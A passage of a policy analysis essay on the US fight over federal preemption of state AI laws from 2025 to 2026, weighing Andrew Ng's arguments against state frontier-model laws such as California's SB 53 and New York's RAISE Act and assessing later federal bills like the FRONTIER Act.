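O'Donoghue called the moratorium a prohibition rather than preemption in the traditional sense, because Congress would not have replaced the state laws with a federal standard. She rejected Thierer's comparison with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which began as a three-year ban on one narrow kind of tax. Even the tobacco industry, when it asked Congress to override state smoking rules in 1965, realised that it would have to accept federal warning labels in return. LawAI accepted that Congress has sometimes preempted state law simply to deregulate, but the tobacco example still shows how unusual it was to offer an industry so much relief from state law while requiring so little in return.

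The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development that Ng had opposed, ran a video advertisement against the moratorium. Its chief government affairs officer, Jason Van Beek, said that a nail salon in Washington would have more rules to follow than the AI companies. The institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) repeated the claim. It was an exaggeration, because AI companies would still have had to obey federal law and at least some general state law.

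### Opponents who would accept preemption

Opponents of the moratorium disagreed about whether Congress should ever override state AI laws. Associations of counties, mayors, city managers and state governments most strongly opposed any override. In a joint letter of 26 June 2025, published by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO, 2025), they asked Congress to remove the moratorium and to oppose any future attempt to preempt state or local AI policy.

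Others objected mainly that Congress was offering nothing in return. ARI's president, Brad Carson, saw room for a debate about preempting "a targeted set" of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time. Amodei said a national transparency standard could supersede state transparency laws. O'Donoghue thought Congress might arrive at some kind of preemption bill after holding hearings and talking to the states. The Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, Michael Kleinman, condemned preemption "without meaningful guardrails" in March 2026 (Jones, *Statement: Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, 2026), which seems to leave open preemption that includes such guardrails.

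Among Democrats in Colorado, the disagreement over the moratorium could be narrow. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but he cautioned against complex regulation when he did so and urged a federal solution, according to the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. In May 2025 he backed the federal moratorium, though his office said he would have preferred one shorter than ten years. His spokeswoman told KUNC that he wanted to preempt state law "for several years" so that Congress could work out consumer protections for all 50 states (*As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*, 2025).

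Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wanted much the same result as Polis. He admitted that his state's law needed a good deal of improvement and that differing state laws could impose unnecessary costs. He thought the best arrangement in most areas was a strong federal standard that replaced state rules and that state attorneys general could enforce. But in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, he rejected a broad moratorium before such a standard existed, while Polis was willing to suspend state laws first and trust Congress to write a replacement.

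Many opponents were worried about children's safety, fraud or artists' rights and had little interest in catastrophic risks from future models. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published a few days after the Senate vote, gives ARI, Encode and LawAI much of the credit for changing Senator Blackburn's mind, but describes the result as a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had accepted a compromise while she believed it protected children and musicians. The newsletter's author bet that a moratorium limited to laws like California's SB 1047, which dealt with extreme risks, would have passed. Ng preferred a similarly narrow moratorium.

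### The response to later plans

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Attorneys general again wrote to Congress (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025), as did more than 290 state legislators (MacKenzie, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*). The attempt failed. When President Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws in December, Gounardes and Bores accused him of giving technology billionaires what they wanted (*Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway*, 2025). Bores denied that the RAISE Act was the kind of onerous law Trump said he was targeting. He told Delaware Public Media (2025) that it was largely based on promises AI companies had already made and was meant to stop them from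 breaking those promises.

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is a better test of the opponents' position. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* explains that states could still pass generally applicable laws and regulate models after companies had deployed them. The draft is much closer to Ng's suggestion in length and scope than the House's ban was.

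State legislators opposed it anyway. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against it, including Bores, Gounardes, Guffey and Larson. Only 51 had signed the letter of June 2025, so most were new to the campaign. Republicans made up half of the signatories in June 2025 and almost half in June 2026, with a lower share in between:

| Letter | Target | Signatories | States | Democrats | Republicans |
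|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | 260 | 50 | 129 | 130 |
| November 2025 | Preemption in the defence bill | More than 290 | 43 | 176 | 103 |
| June 2026 | Three-year ban on state rules for model development | 203 | 42 | 104 | 98 |

Each count also includes one independent, and the party figures for November cover only 280 people.

The 2026 signatories again complained that Congress would override state laws without replacing them. They expected to lose laws about training models on copyrighted works or child abuse images, and laws meant to stop developers from building models that discriminate against workers or homebuyers. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also mentions data centres and chatbots that encourage self-harm. The draft's limits suggest that states could still deal with many of those problems, but the legislators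 predicted that technology companies would use the ban in court against laws it was not meant to cover. For instance, a company could argue that a law requiring it to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm regulates development, because it can only comply by training the chatbot differently.

Some safety advocates thought the draft's federal rules were too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Amodei had also come to want more than transparency, and argued in an essay that month that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his proposal as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios expected critics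 to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, a charge Ng had been making against large AI companies since 2023.

In September 2026, 23 states called on Congress to regulate AI, warning that unchecked development could endanger the country, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

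## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier models, and Congress had repeatedly failed to agree on a law that would override them. Some of the predictions Ng and his opponents made in 2025 can now be compared with what happened.

### Whether developers' duties hamper open source

Ng expected duties on model developers to hold back open-source AI without making anyone safer. Supporters of these duties thought they would reduce the chance of a disaster. Legislators dropped some of the strictest duties after 2024:

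| Bill or act | Outcome | Main developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, audits, reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Amended before it took effect | Those spending over $100 million on training frontier models | Published safety plan, incident reports, no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
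| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit |

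Ng called SB 1047's requirements ambiguous or technically infeasible. "Ambiguous" is fair, but "infeasible" overstates what the final text required. It asked developers to take "reasonable care", not to give the guarantee against misuse that Ng said nobody could give. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so an open-source developer would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. But the duty of care did extend to versions that others had modified cheaply, so a developer could not have known in advance whether a court would consider an open release reasonable.

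Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for a reason close to Ng's argument. PYMNTS quotes Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored how and where people would use an AI system. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also regulates developers.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was milder than SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment noted that it departed from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as developer liability, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes it as primarily a transparency bill. Its $100 million threshold excluded small open-source projects, and it exempted universities' research. But it had no general exemption for open source, and it banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, a ban that the amended act dropped. Ng's objection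 was strongest against this ban, because a company the size of Meta might have decided that it could not safely publish a model's weights.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take, and to follow what they publish. The capabilities it covers are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's escape from its developer's control (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The law does not make a developer liable for every later misuse, and it treats open and proprietary models alike. Its revenue threshold also addresses much of Ng's complaint that rules based on model size could burden a developer with no revenue.

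His third example, the Texas draft, fits his argument less well. It belonged to a group of bills that spread to nearly 20 states, according to Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, a newsletter article by a critic of the bills. Colorado's 2024 law, the model for what such bills could become, mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. By Ng's own distinction, those are mostly rules on applications. The act that Texas passed does cover developers, but mainly for intentions that someone releasing a general-purpose model does not have. It prohibits, for example, systems built with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank that supported the act.

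So far both sides have argued from the texts of these laws more than from their effects. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who works on federal AI bills, pointed out that many of the world's top AI companies were still in California eleven months after SB 53 took effect (Trahan 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). This is weak evidence, because a company that left but kept selling there would probably still have to comply. It is more telling that the American Enterprise Institute, which had published an article supporting the moratorium, later accepted part of the states' approach. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

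A better test would compare open-model releases by companies above and below the $500 million threshold, before and after January 2026. A fall only among the larger companies would support Ng's position. The laws' effect on safety is harder to measure, but the incident reports that states now collect should at least show whether developers are catching serious problems that they would otherwise not have disclosed.

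In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, Ng also dismissed the "critical harms" in the RAISE Act as theoretical. That was hard to defend for cyberattacks by November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group broke into only a few of them, and the harm fell far short of what SB 53 counts as a catastrophe, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, which the developer of an open model could not have done. This difference is a reason for concern about open models, but it also means that duties designed for proprietary models suit them badly.

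### How much the patchwork costs

Supporters of the moratorium often cited the roughly 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025. But companies only have to comply with bills that become law, and the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted about 75 enacted measures by the middle of that year and about 100, in 38 states, in a later count for 2025. Even the later figure overstates the burden on business, because it includes resolutions and rules for the states' own agencies.

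The number of bills rose again in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, cited in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report that ABC News published in June. The report also found that legislators had moved from broad laws to narrower ones, such as limits on how chatbots may interact with children. Hyperdimensional reported that the Colorado-style bills had failed nearly everywhere. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026 with a law based on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the new version removed important testing requirements.

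State laws on frontier AI models have become more alike than supporters of the moratorium feared, while rules on everyday uses have multiplied. The remaining differences between the frontier laws look manageable. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A company can meet both deadlines by following the shorter one, although it has to file two reports. Laws on hiring software or chatbots may be harder to reconcile, and they apply to many more businesses.

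Estimates of the total cost of differing state laws come mostly from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from large technology companies, estimated that differing state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. It assumed that Congress would not act and that states would keep passing privacy laws, and it counted only the cost to businesses of laws outside their home states. Those out-of-state costs are the right kind to count, but the total depends on how many states legislate and how much their laws differ, and it is limited evidence of what state AI laws would cost.

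The cost of a single state's rules can depend heavily on their design. California's privacy regulator estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in their first year, then narrowed the rules considerably. The figure covers much more than AI and measures the cost of regulation in one state, whereas the patchwork argument is about the extra cost of each additional state's rules. To measure that, researchers would need companies' actual spending, separated by state and company size. If each additional state added little cost, most of the burden would remain under an equally strict federal law.

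### Which companies wanted regulation

Ng blamed businesses that exaggerate AI's dangers to get laws against their competitors. This accusation had some basis in 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models, the kind of rule Ng feared most.

By 2025 most of the largest companies were on Ng's side of the moratorium debate. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon (where Ng is a director), Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state AI bills. OpenAI, Google and Meta had also opposed SB 1047, although OpenAI and Google would have been among the companies with the most to gain if the bill had protected the leading developers of proprietary models from open-source competition.

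Anthropic fits Ng's account better. It opposed the moratorium, endorsed SB 53 and sells proprietary models. In early 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports politicians who favour AI regulation, and was the group's only disclosed donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic may both believe what it says about the risks and benefit from the rules, and its support for a law does not show which matters more to it.

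The best-known group on the other side is Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web (2026) reported that it and a newer fund wanted a single national framework to override state rules, and wanted to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher rules. Transformer found that one industry campaign group had put at least $300,000 into fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025.

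By mid-2026, AI-focused political funds had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets in an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry association, told Fortune (2026) that the spending was partly meant to signal to other politicians that if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input, they could expect Leading the Future to target them and Public First Action to support them.

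If Ng discredits his opponents by pointing to their financial interests, he weakens his own side's case too. Companies can capture regulation by preventing rules as well as by winning rules that burden their competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm, a16z, profits if the companies it funds face fewer duties, and its stated policy is close to Ng's. Its paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* recommends that states regulate harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination.

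Lobbying records are unlikely to settle the dispute over regulatory capture, because companies must tell Congress which bills they lobbied on and roughly how much they spent, but not which side they took. The texts of the laws are better evidence. A law that burdened start-ups while sparing the largest companies would fit Ng's theory, but the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do roughly the opposite.

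### Whether Congress would have used a pause

Ng cited the European Union as a place where regulators had learned. But when he wrote in July 2025, the EU had not amended the text of its AI Act. Later that month, it published a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, developers who sign must adopt safety frameworks and report within two days any incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the act's binding duties.

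The larger change came in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months. The duties on developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect that August. So the EU did reconsider, as Ng said, but the main rules it wanted to delay apply to uses of AI, the kind of regulation he generally prefers.

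Texas is a better example for Ng. Legislators there narrowed their bill within about six months. The Texas Public Policy Foundation described the work as a several-year process that included an AI council and study committees between sessions. This supports Ng's view that study improves laws, but not that a moratorium is needed for it.

Congress made less progress. In November 2025 President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI, while Republicans were trying to add preemption to the annual defence bill. A letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025) on 26 November warned congressional leaders against reviving a sweeping moratorium. After the attempt failed, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband money, much as Cruz's version of the moratorium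 had.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. In June 2026 the Associated Press reported no indication that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money under the order. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) mentions challenges to Colorado's AI act from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and Colorado rewrote the act before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override acts like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

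The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The draft Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released that June, came closer to a bargain. In return for three years of preemption, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call reported that the draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

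Trahan and Obernolte took the frontier-model part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. In return, the federal duties would be heavier than those in any of the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to give licensed outside assessors continuous access to their records. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable period of up to 90 days on a full one. Ng favours federal preemption, but this version would regulate the technology more strictly than the state bills he opposed.

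The act made little progress. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. By early December, Congress had enacted neither a moratorium nor federal rules for frontier models. If the two-year pause Ng suggested had begun in July 2025, 17 of its 24 months would have passed without a replacement.

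Supporters of a pause argue that Congress would have worked faster if the states had stopped. They may be right, but the state laws also gave Congress something to work from. The FRONTIER Act covers many of the same subjects as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, and Trahan called the states' rules a blueprint. Even the narrow pause Ng suggested could have blocked those three state laws, because all of them impose duties on model developers.

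Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, which changes what kind of federal law is likely. They plan bills on independent testing and on companies' liability for harm, but Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

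Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. This would meet the main objection of the legislators who wrote to Congress in June. It would do much less for companies that want one set of rules, because Illinois or California could still go further, and somebody would have to decide which state laws counted as stricter.
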